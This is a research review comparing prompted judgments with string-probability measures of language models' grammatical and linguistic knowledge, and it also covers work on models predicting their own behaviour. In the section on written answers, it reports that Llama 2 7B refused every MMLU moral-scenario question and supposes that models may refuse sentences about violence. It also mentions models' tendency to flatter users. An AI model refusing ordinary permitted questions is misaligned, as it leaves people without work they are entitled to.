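A prompt can be useful even if its answers don't follow the ratio of two string probabilities, because researchers often only need it to pick the right sentence from a pair. With an open model, they can test the same pairs by prompting and by comparing string probabilities, then see how often each method is right. In the early comparisons, string probability was nearly always more accurate. By 2026 the best forced-choice prompts were more accurate on some material, but those results used a scoring rule that many users of closed models can't apply.

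### Four tasks on early models

Hu and Levy compared the two methods on four tasks, which they ordered by how far each one is from predicting the next word.

| Task | Material | What direct measurement scores | What the prompt asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 openings of news articles | The true last word | Which word comes next |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs | Two possible last words, such as "arrow" and "interview" | Which of the two words is likelier |
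| Sentence judgment | 735 minimal pairs | Each whole sentence | Whether one sentence is good English, yes or no |
| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | Each whole sentence | Which sentence is better English, 1 or 2 |

The news articles dated from late March 2023, so the models were very unlikely to have seen them in training. The minimal pairs came from two collections that test English grammar, SyntaxGym (345 pairs) and BLiMP (390).

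Hu and Levy tested three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models, text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Flan-T5 does not process a sentence strictly from left to right, so they hid each word in turn and added up the log-probabilities the model gave the hidden words. This sum only approximates the string's log-probability, because the model predicts each hidden word from the words on both sides of it.

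The researchers wrote three prompts for each task. For word prediction, one was a short question followed by the unfinished sentence. Another was an instruction that began "You are a helpful writing assistant". The third gave the unfinished sentence first, then a question and the word "Answer:", so that more text separated the sentence from the model's reply. In both comparison tasks, they presented the options in both orders and averaged the results.

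Direct measurement nearly always scored highest, with a few exceptions. The smallest Flan-T5 predicted words best after the instruction. The largest Flan-T5 did relatively well with the prompt that ended in "Answer:", and so did the two davinci models on word comparison.

Every model that performed above chance did better when the prompt showed a pair of sentences than when it showed one. Part of that difference comes from the scoring. With single-sentence prompts, a model had to meet a fixed threshold for each sentence, giving "Yes" a higher probability than "No" after the grammatical sentence and the reverse after the ungrammatical one. Under direct measurement, it only had to give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The single-sentence task therefore exaggerates the weakness of prompting.

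Hu and Levy also checked whether the two methods agreed item by item. For each pair of sentences, they took the difference in log-probability between the sentences and the difference between the two answers to the prompt, then correlated these differences across pairs. For word prediction, they correlated the log-probabilities the two methods gave to the true last word. The correlations broadly weakened from word prediction to sentence comparison. They also weakened as the prompts became less like direct measurement, from the short question, which was closest to it, to the prompt ending in "Answer:", which was furthest away. Some weakening is expected because both methods score the same word in word prediction, whereas in sentence comparison one scores a whole sentence and the other scores the digit 1 or 2.

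In a small trial in Chinese with text-davinci-003, however, prompting was more accurate than direct measurement on sentence comparison. Each of the three prompts was right on about 80% of pairs, and direct measurement on about 60%. Hu and Levy suggest that a model trained mainly on English may score a Chinese sentence badly when it stands alone, and that the Chinese text of the prompt may help.

They concluded that a model's failure on a prompt does not show that it lacks the knowledge in question. The evidence supports this well for the models they tested, but it is weaker support for a general ranking of the two methods, because they tried only three wordings per task, gave no solved examples, and tested no chat model.

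### Better prompts and better scoring

A year later, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, argued that Hu and Levy had tried only basic versions of both methods. They compared nine:

- Three scores for the bare sentence: its log-probability, the mean per token, and a version with a milder correction for length.
- The same three scores for the sentence inside a template, such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", followed by the sentence.
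- The log-probability of a longer template that contains both sentences and states that A is acceptable while B is not.
- A forced choice between A and B.
- A yes/no question about each sentence, scored by comparing the probability of "Yes" for one sentence with its probability for the other.

They ran these methods on four open models, the largest of which was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The English test was all of BLiMP, which has 67 types of sentence pair and 1,000 pairs of each type. The Chinese test, CLiMP, has 16 types, also with 1,000 pairs each. Every template and prompt had five wordings. The table gives the average accuracy in English for the four methods most relevant here.

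| Model | Bare sentence | Sentence in a template | "Yes" compared | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 79.6% | 84.4% | 73.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3, tuned | 77.1% | 83.5% | 88.9% | 81.9% |
| Mixtral, base | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 76.5% |
| Mixtral, tuned | 82.3% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2, base | 80.4% | 83.9% | 89.0% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2, tuned | 79.7% | 80.1% | 86.8% | 82.5% |

Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" gave the best result for every model except the base version of Llama 3. Two of this method's scores were slightly above the 88.6% that people reach on BLiMP by majority vote. In Chinese, the template was the best method for all six models tested, scoring 82.9% to 87.9%.

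The template works by changing the context in which the model scores the sentence. Write $t$ for the template and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two sentences. Since $t$ is the same both times, it cancels:

$$\log P(t\,s_1) - \log P(t\,s_2) = \log P(s_1 \mid t) - \log P(s_2 \mid t)$$

The score is therefore still a string probability, but the model computes it after an introduction stating that an acceptable sentence comes next. This should lower the probability of an error, since people who write such an introduction usually follow it with a correct sentence.

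The template with both sentences did far worse, at 58.5% to 72.1% in English. Ide and colleagues think that models struggle with the identifiers A and B. Another reason is that the researcher compares a text with $s_1$ as A and $s_2$ as B to a text with the two swapped. Both texts contain the same two sentences, so most of what makes one sentence more probable than the other cancels out, leaving the effect of the claim about A and B.

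Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" needs no threshold, and it depends little on sentence length because the answer is always one word. Ide and colleagues correlated success on each pair with the difference in length between its two sentences. In English the correlation was −0.02 for the "Yes" comparison and −0.12 for the template.

Dividing the bare sentence scores by the number of tokens lowered their accuracy by 2 to 3 points in English and by 9 to 11 in Chinese, so it did not solve the length problem. A researcher who tests a closed model by prompting and open models by mean log-probability, as Oba and Sugawara did, may therefore be putting the open models at a disadvantage.

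In English, the forced choice between A and B beat the bare string probability for three models and lost to it for three. In Chinese, it lost for all six, by 4.5 to 15.2 points. Ide and colleagues attribute this partly to label preference. They showed each pair only once, in random order, so a bias could still lower the scores.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much the bias lowers accuracy. The base version of Mixtral answered "A" on 70.1% of the English pairs and was right on 76.5%. If the correct sentence was A half the time, the model was right on about 97% of the pairs where the answer was A and 56% of those where it was B. If the bias also shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every pair, and the model's preferences follow a bell curve across the pairs, its accuracy without the bias would be about 84%, slightly above its string-probability score. The same calculation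 for the base version of Llama 3 in Chinese raises its accuracy only from 68% to about 72%, still below its string-probability score of 83.2%. Bias could therefore account for Mixtral's poor result in English, but not for Llama 3's in Chinese.

The template and the "Yes" comparison made different mistakes. The "Yes" comparison was more accurate on subject–verb agreement for most models, while the template was more accurate on quantifiers, as in "No boy knew fewer than six guys". Combining them by majority vote raised the accuracy of Qwen2's base version to 90.2%. Both methods were less accurate on pairs whose sentences contain the same words in a different order, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Accuracy averaged 71.6% on such pairs and 87.9% on the rest, whereas people scored 83.1% and 89.7%.

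### Task demands and model size

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) explains the weakness of prompting with an idea from developmental psychology. A child may have an ability but fail a test of it because the test also requires something else, such as remembering several facts or understanding an odd question. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. For instance, babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word.

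To answer a prompt asking which of two sentences is more grammatical, a model has to interpret the question, apply what it has learned about grammar to both sentences, and connect the result with the digit 1 or 2. Computing a string's probability requires none of these steps. If stronger models handle the extra steps better, the difference between the two methods should shrink as models grow. If small models only had learned less grammar, they would do badly with both methods.

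Hu and Frank tested 13 open base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, they used 650 sentence pairs from BLiMP and the pairs that Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had written for the dispute over yes-responses. They prompted the models to choose which of two sentences was "more grammatically correct" and averaged accuracy over both sentence orders. For word prediction, they used passages whose last word depends on the whole text.

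They measured the gap in grammar as a difference of log-odds:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{a_D}{1-a_D} - \log\frac{a_P}{1-a_P}$$

Here $a_D$ is the accuracy of direct measurement and $a_P$ is the accuracy of the prompt. In an invented example, a small model with $a_D$ = 80% and $a_P$ = 55% has a gap of 1.2. A large model with $a_D$ = 85% and $a_P$ = 75% has a gap of 0.6.

On both tasks, the accuracy gap between prompted judgments and computed probabilities shrank as model size increased. The statistical evidence is good for word prediction (p = 0.005) but only just passes the usual threshold for grammar (p = 0.046). Two model families, Pythia and OLMo, showed no clear change in the gap on the grammar task. Their models scored close to chance when prompted at every size, so a change would have been hard to detect.

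Hu and Frank also tested OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model at ten stages of its training. Its direct word predictions improved quickly and then levelled off, while its prompted ones kept improving more steadily. Further training, as well as greater size, therefore helps a model respond to prompts.

More recent work on base models is consistent with these findings. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked six base models, with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, whether single sentences were grammatical, and gave solved examples in the prompt. Two of the smallest models were close to chance on BLiMP. A simple classifier that read the models' internal states did better than prompting for every model and dataset, which shows that the models represented the distinction internally even where the prompt failed to elicit it.

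Instruction tuning seems to matter as well as model size. When Ide and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" from the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3, it scored only 73.6%, six points below its score from string probabilities. The instruction-tuned version scored 88.9%. The effect of tuning varies by model, since Qwen2's base version did well without it.

Task demands could explain the gap closing, but not prompting overtaking string probability. If prompting requires the same knowledge plus extra steps, it can at best match string probability. But Ide and colleagues' "Yes" comparison beat string probability by up to 12 points, and Song and colleagues found prompts slightly ahead in large models, so something must also make string probability less accurate.

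### Forced choice overtakes string probability

Robert Pasternak proposed an answer in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, using test material on focus, the stress that marks one word as the important one. Suppose Mary gave her teacher and her friend a book each, and gave no other presents. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, because the teacher got nothing else, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false, because the friend got one too. In most of the material, both sentences are good English, and only the context makes one better.

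Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs by hand, in six groups.

| Group | Pairs | Context | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" | 52 | Larry's Pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else | Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR |
| Answers to questions | 50 | Who did Phil give a book to? | Phil gave a book to the SENATOR |
| "Too" | 50 | The senior engineer received a bonus, | and the JUNIOR engineer got a bonus, too |
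| "Usually", "mostly" and the like | 40 | When Dolly buys rugs, it is mostly with cash | Dolly mostly uses CASH to buy rugs |
| Denials | 40 | Sarah considered a green shirt but bought a red one | Sarah didn't buy the GREEN shirt |
| Contrasts after a denial | 50 | Sandy didn't unlock the door. | The door is still LOCKED |

Each pair appeared in eight versions, one for each way of marking the stress: capitals, underlining, and two kinds each of bold, italic and emphasis codes. That made 2,256 pairs in all. The 17 instruction-tuned models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters.

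The direct score was the log-probability of each sentence given the context, with the sentence placed in the assistant's turn of a chat. Pasternak also used two forced-choice prompts and two yes/no prompts. For the forced choice, he combined the label probabilities from both orders, as described earlier.

String probability was above chance for all 17 models. In the small models it was much more accurate than both kinds of prompt, as Hu and Levy would have predicted, and the prompts generally improved with model size. In five of the 34 combinations of a model with a forced-choice prompt, however, the prompt was significantly more accurate than string probability. The lead was modest in the one combination with Qwen3.5 27B and wide in the other four, which came from the Gemma 4 models with 12, 26 and 31 billion parameters. The best result was 95.3%, from Gemma 4 31B with one of the forced-choice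 prompts, and the other prompt gave 91.7%. Both beat that model's string probability in each of the six groups, so no single kind of sentence explains the lead.

Prompt wording still mattered. With the 12-billion- and 26-billion-parameter Gemma models, only one of the two forced-choice prompts did significantly better, and with Qwen3.5 27B, only the other did.

Pasternak also tested the models on every pair without its context, to see whether they could guess the answer from the sentences alone. In "Mary greeted the vicar", for example, "vicar" is a more natural word to stress than "the". The larger models did slightly better than chance without the context, but much worse than with it.

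### Testing the explanation with invented markers

Pasternak's explanation is that chat models rarely put a word in bold or capitals for emphasis unless the preceding text does. Any sentence with a marked word is therefore an improbable reply, and its probability may depend on where the marked word falls as well as on whether the stress is right. In a forced choice, the marked sentences are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to produce them. Presenting both sentences together also makes it clear that the stress is what matters.

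If this is right, stranger markers should reduce the accuracy of string probability more than that of forced choice. Pasternak tested this with ten random strings of three to five symbols, which can't have been common in any model's training data. Each string came before the stressed word and was mirrored after it, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday".

Accuracy generally fell, as expected, but string probability stayed above chance for every model. The models had evidently learned something about focus that did not depend on a familiar marker. String probability lost more accuracy than forced choice for nearly every model, and forced choice was significantly more accurate in 12 cases, up from 5. Because a method that starts with higher accuracy has more to lose, Pasternak repeated the comparison accounting for accuracy in the first experiment, and the difference remained.

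This is good evidence that unusual text puts string probability at a disadvantage. It does not show that string probability must lose on such text, because a researcher can adjust the direct score. One way is to subtract each sentence's log-probability without the context $C$:

$$\big[\log P(s_1 \mid C) - \log P(s_1)\big] - \big[\log P(s_2 \mid C) - \log P(s_2)\big]$$

This removes whatever makes a marker improbable in a given position regardless of context. If the adjusted score were then as accurate as forced choice, that would support Pasternak's explanation and weaken the case for preferring the prompt.

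The yes/no prompts did badly. They were the weakest method with ordinary markers and close to chance with invented ones, whereas in Ide and colleagues' English test the yes/no question was the best method. The scoring can't be the reason, because the two rules are equivalent. Pasternak counted a pair as correct when

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid s_1)}{P(\text{No} \mid s_1)} > \log\frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid s_2)}{P(\text{No} \mid s_2)}$$

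where $s_1$ is the better sentence. This holds exactly when "Yes" has the larger share of the two answers after $s_1$, which is Ide and colleagues' rule.

The test sentences are a likelier reason. A reader can find the error in "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" without seeing another sentence, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" has no such error and sounds wrong only as a reply to a particular question. The problem becomes obvious when the sentence is shown beside its partner. The forced choices also differed, since Pasternak used both orders and Ide and colleagues used one. Pasternak adds that better yes/no prompts might have improved the results.

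Three things limit how far these results generalise. The experiments cover one phenomenon, and Pasternak suggests testing others that models seldom produce, such as nonsense, non-standard dialects and plain falsehoods. All the models were instruction-tuned, and tuning can make string probability less accurate, as Kauf and colleagues found with Mistral, so string probability might have been more accurate with a base model. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading closed models have.

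Neither method is reliably better for ordinary sentences in a strong model. String probability is the safer choice for small models, and forced choice works better when the sentences are unlike anything the model would generate.

### From answer probabilities to written answers

All these studies used models whose probabilities the researchers could see. Most compared the probabilities of the answer tokens at the start of the reply, such as "1" and "2" or "A" and "B", even if the model would have written neither. A user who sees only text has to rely on the written reply, which may contain neither answer.

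Prompted judgments and computed probabilities can differ a great deal. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two in six instruction-tuned models. The researchers took the label with the highest probability as the first token, then let the model write its whole reply and used a trained classifier to extract the choice. The results below are for MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter.

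| Model | Choices that differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The written answers were more accurate than the first-token choices in all six models. The gap was largest in the two smaller Llama 2 models, at 6 and 7 points, and these models' written answers also differed most often from their first-token choices. A model that opens with "Sure" has not yet reached its answer, so the labels' probabilities at that point are a poor guide to that answer. This is reassuring for someone who reads only the text, because it suggests that first-token studies have underrated prompting more often than they have overrated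 it.

Refusals are an exception. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so its written answers scored zero, while the first-token method still produced an answer to every question. Models might also refuse to judge the likelihood of sentences about violence or crime.

Showing the format by example could also bias the models. With Llama 2 70B, the first-token method gave C for about 85% of survey questions when the example ended in "Answer: C", compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. The written answers were more evenly spread across the options.

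*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, measured how much a model's choices varied when the options were shuffled, on a scale where zero means that the model always chose the same option. For Llama 2 7B, the value was 1.04 by first token and 0.68 by written answer. For Mistral 7B, whose written answers usually matched its first tokens, it was 0.52 both ways. Some of the order bias in first-token studies may therefore come from reading the wrong token. But 0.68 is far from zero, so a researcher who reads written answers also needs both orders.

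The mismatch persists in newer models, but open models have a simple remedy. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) starts the model's reply with text ending in "my answer is:". The table shows how often the most probable next token on MMLU was one of the permitted labels with this opening.

| Model | No opening | With the opening |
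|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

With the opening, the first-token scores were often as accurate as free written answers. Asking in the prompt for the label alone helped less, and less consistently. Pasternak also used an opening, "My answer is", in some prompts, which makes it more likely that those probabilities reflect what the model would have written. Ide and colleagues allowed only the tokens A and B, because many replies in early trials broke the format.

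Sampling can also make a model's reply differ from its most probable label. At a temperature of zero, a model that writes its label first will write the most probable one, so the reply and the probabilities give the same answer, as *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, points out. At higher temperatures they can disagree. If the two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a sampled reply will contradict the more probable label 30% of the time. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) finds that, for pronouns, the minimum amount of this disagreement depends on how dominant the most probable token is.

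The comparisons between prompting and string probability all scored immediate answers, so they provide no direct evidence about GPT-6 Astra or any other model whose reasoning users can't switch off. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that first-token probabilities do not measure the answer a model gives after reasoning.

### Which results a text-only user can reproduce

The scoring rules also decide how far the results carry over.

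| Prompt | Score in the study | With written answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Levy, sentence comparison | Higher-probability digit, averaged over both orders | Same score at temperature zero, if the model writes the digit first |
| Hu and Frank, grammar | Higher-probability digit, averaged over both orders | Same score, on the same condition |
| Ide and colleagues, A or B | Letter chosen in one random order, all other tokens blocked | Nearly the same, apart from replies that break the format |
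| Ide and colleagues, "Yes" compared | Probability of "Yes" for each sentence | Only an estimate, from many samples |
| Pasternak, forced choice | Log-probabilities of the labels, added over both orders | Same result only for pairs where both orders agree |

A text-only user can't fully reproduce the two most successful kinds of prompt. In the "Yes" comparison, suppose a model answers "yes" 98% of the time to one sentence and 93% of the time to the other. With 100 replies for each sentence, the 5-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so even 200 replies leave the ranking of this pair uncertain. At temperature zero, the model would answer "yes" to both sentences, and the user would learn nothing about their ranking.

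The loss is smaller for a forced choice, but it can still be large. Suppose that the summed log-probabilities pick the right sentence on 95% of pairs, and that the model's bias is stronger than its preference on a fifth of these correct pairs. With only the written letters, the model's answer to each pair in that fifth is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair earns half a point. If the bias changes none of the wrong answers, the score falls from 95% to 85.5%, although the model's preferences are the same. Written letters are therefore unlikely to match Gemma 4 31B's 95.3% unless the model has very little bias.

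The trend with size is more encouraging for closed models. GPT-5.4 scored 91.6% to 100% on Yang and colleagues' grammatical pairs, answering with single letters in random order, which suggests that forced choice no longer causes it much trouble on clear cases. Nobody outside OpenAI can compute string probabilities for the model, so these scores don't show which method would have been more accurate. In Chinese, forced choice was less accurate than string probability even in a model with 70 billion parameters, which is a reason for caution with other languages.

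A researcher who plans to use a closed model can first try the same prompt and sentences on a strong open model. Scoring the open model by the letters it writes, its label probabilities and its string probabilities shows how much accuracy drops with each step away from direct measurement on those sentences. The closed model may still behave differently, but a prompt that fails on the open model because of format or bias will probably need changing before the main test.

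## What a prompted judgment measures

When prompted, a model can pick the grammatical sentence from nearly every pair, yet its answers can still be a poor guide to its string probabilities. The invented log-odds below give an example. Positive numbers favour the grammatical sentence, and models X and Y have identical string probabilities.

| Pair | String probability, X and Y | X, prompted | Y, prompted |
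|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | 3 |

X answers three of the four pairs correctly, and Y answers all four. But X's answers correlate with its string probabilities at 0.99, while Y's correlate with its own at −0.23. X's one wrong answer, on pair 4, repeats the mistake in its string probabilities. Y's answers are useful for testing whether a model can tell good sentences from bad, but X's are the better substitute for string probability.

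Prompted answers that are more accurate than string probability, as they are in some large models, can't simply be copying it.

### Accuracy and agreement in 21 open models

Song and colleagues tested both questions on models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their grammar experiment used 670 sentence pairs from BLiMP and 378 from *Linguistic Inquiry*. Five of their prompts showed both sentences in a pair, and three showed only one. Some asked which sentence was better, more acceptable or grammatically correct. Others asked which one the model was "more likely to produce", which is about as close as an ordinary question can come to asking about string probability.

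All the models beat chance by both methods. String probability was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate for models of 70 billion or more. If model size enters the regression in billions of parameters, the fitted accuracy of string probability stays at 84% to 85% between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, while that of prompting rises from 76% to 89%. The curves cross at about 14 billion parameters, well below 70 billion, so the size at which prompting becomes more accurate is uncertain.

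Agreement between the methods was much weaker than their accuracy might suggest. Song and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, with the rate $p_e$ that two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would reach:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa between the prompted judgments and string probability was around 0.25 across models and prompts. Suppose each method is right on 90% of pairs. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on 86.5%, largely because both are usually right. String probability would also be wrong on about a third of the pairs that the prompt gets wrong, compared with a tenth if the mistakes were unrelated.

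Song and colleagues then compared the strength of the preferences. They used only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest, because they could learn little from easy pairs that every model answers the same way. On these 294 pairs, no model's prompted preferences correlated with its own string probabilities above 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 means that one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlations were higher across all 1,048 pairs.

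### Why a model needs a near-twin

A weak correlation between a model's prompted answers and its string probabilities doesn't settle whether the model has privileged access to those probabilities, meaning access that an outsider with the same information lacks. A strong correlation wouldn't settle it either, because both measures reflect the facts of English, so any competent model's answers will correlate with any other competent model's string probabilities.

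Model A's answers could predict A's own string probabilities better than they predict model B's even if A didn't use those probabilities to answer, so this comparison can't show that it did. Suppose A's training text often has "different than" and B's usually has "different from". A's string probabilities will lean towards "different than". If the same text includes advice recommending that usage, A's answers may lean the same way. They would then match A's probabilities better than B's only because A's answers and probabilities came from the same text.

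A near-twin, trained on the same text, removes most of this difference. If A's answers predict A's probabilities better than the twin's, the shared text cannot be the reason. Write $M_A$ for A's prompted preferences across a set of pairs, $D_A$ for its differences in string log-probability, and $D_B$ for the twin's. The evidence for privileged access is then the difference between two correlations:

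$$r(M_A, D_A) - r(M_A, D_B)$$

Song and colleagues had such twins only for OLMo, at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how well an OLMo model's prompted answers correlated with other OLMo models' string probabilities, and how much higher or lower the correlation was with its own probabilities.

| Material | Correlation with other OLMo models | Difference for its own probabilities |
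|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 disputed pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News sentences | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The last four rows come from a word-prediction experiment with 1,000 items of each kind. Each item offered two endings of similar frequency, such as "marriage" and "fielder" after a sentence about Van Gogh proposing. On real sentences, all good models converge on the right word, so any own-model advantage would be small. The nonsense and random sequences have no right answer, so models can differ more, but no advantage appeared there either.

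Song and colleagues also ran a regression across all 21 models that controlled for how similar each pair was. A model's prompted answers generally predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. With similarity controlled for, they predicted the model's own probabilities no better than those of other models. The estimate was slightly higher for less closely related models than for the model itself, which is the opposite of what privileged access would produce.

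This is good evidence against a large own-model advantage, but the more alike the twins are, the smaller the difference the twin test can show. If A's answers came only from its own string probabilities plus noise, their correlation with the twin's probabilities would be roughly their correlation with A's own multiplied by $r(D_A, D_B)$. With an own-model correlation of 0.15 and twins that correlate at 0.95, the difference would be less than 0.01, about the size of the figures in the table.

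The OLMo twins may be very similar. Song and colleagues describe them in an appendix as trained on the same data in different orders. According to Oba and Sugawara, over 90% of OLMo 2's training happens in a first stage, and the 7-billion-parameter model then has three short second-stage runs. If the twins come from those runs, they share most of their training. Prompting worked best in models of 70 billion parameters or more, but that group included no twins. Song and colleagues compared less closely matched models in that group and found no own-model advantage, though they acknowledge that a larger or closed model might show one.

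Closed models have failed a similar test about their sampling temperature. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the real temperature. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same text. Likewise, a chat model asked which sentence it is more likely to write could be judging the sentences rather than its own probabilities.

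### Training a model to predict itself

Positive evidence of privileged access comes mainly from models trained for the purpose. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of the reply they would give to a prompt, without writing the reply. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour and compared the two.

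Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model predicted it. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. After further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions moved towards the new behaviour, which could not have happened if the model were only repeating memorised facts about the old one.

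The two models in each comparison differed, so some of the advantage may come from similarity rather than access. Llama may simply learn to predict Llama's behaviour more easily than GPT-4o does. The changed-behaviour test makes it less likely that similarity explains the whole advantage. The results before fine-tuning were weak, and the trained models still failed on questions about longer outputs and about their own tendency to flatter users.

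Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model may simulate its own reply internally and read off the property it was asked about. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that this would be privileged access but not introspection in a strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own internal states as such. The distinction matters less to a researcher who wants string probabilities and needs answers that track them, whatever the mechanism. Length is a greater obstacle, because simulating a reply to find its second character is much simpler than multiplying out the probabilities of two whole sentences.

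More recent work found that training can improve self-prediction without giving a model a consistent advantage over outsiders. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt will change their answer. In one example, a misleading addition to a simple arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models predicted that the edit would not change their answer.

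Some of the questions concerned how often a model's output would have a certain feature, which makes them closer to questions about likelihood. Claude Opus 4.7 put the probability that its code would use one of a list of built-in functions at 0.92, but only one of five samples did. Five samples give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but if that rate were 0.92, a result that low would occur in about one of every 5,000 sets of five samples. Zeng and colleagues chose the case to illustrate a failure, so it isn't evidence of how common such errors are.

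Zeng and colleagues scored each model against a simple rule that always predicts the model's most common behaviour. Otherwise, a model that changes its answer on only 5% of problems could score 95% by always predicting no change. Reinforcement learning improved this adjusted score in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. But after training, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. The comparison between Qwen and GPT-OSS did show an advantage for self-prediction on one task. Zeng and colleagues conclude that general capability mattered at least as much as whether a model was predicting its own behaviour.

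In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues report a result more favourable to self-access. They trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. The explanations often fit the trained model's own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the model it had learned to explain. This happened only while the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour.

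| Study | Special training | What the answers should match | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, on grammar and word prediction | None | String probabilities | None found |
| Binder and colleagues | Fine-tuning on the model's own behaviour | Properties of short replies | Yes, against a different model |
| Zeng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on the model's own behaviour | Answers and how they change | Not consistent |
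| Guo and colleagues | Training on explanations of similar models | The model's current behaviour | Often, under certain conditions |

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. The studies don't contradict each other, because a model may be able to learn self-prediction even if it doesn't do it without training. Song and colleagues tested models without special training, which is also the situation when someone sends an ordinary chat model two sentences. None of the training studies measured whether a model could learn to report the string probabilities of given sentences.

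### Three readings of a prompted judgment

If a prompted judgment doesn't directly report string probability, one possibility is that it gives imperfect access to the same underlying knowledge. Hu and Levy take this view. They treat string probabilities as an expression of what a model has learned, and prompting as a test of whether the model can also report the result of applying that knowledge. They compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) likewise treats the ability to give a judgment as separate from having learned the distinction being judged.

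This reading explains why small models do badly when prompted and why the gap narrows as models grow. It is less able to explain the results for large models, whose prompted answers are more accurate than their string probabilities but agree with them only weakly. However, string probability depends on a sentence's message as well as its grammar, so it may also be an imperfect measure of the underlying knowledge. If so, a version of this reading could still be right. Prompting and string probability could be two noisy measures of the same knowledge, each with its own errors, and a kappa of 0.25 would be unsurprising.

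Research on models' internal states gives this version some support. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on models' internal states for 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged copies with words added, removed or shuffled. It separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than string probability did, but was worse at separating plausible from implausible ones. Its scores correlated only weakly with string probability. The six base models therefore held information about grammar that their string probabilities only partly reflected. It is unknown whether prompted answers use this information.

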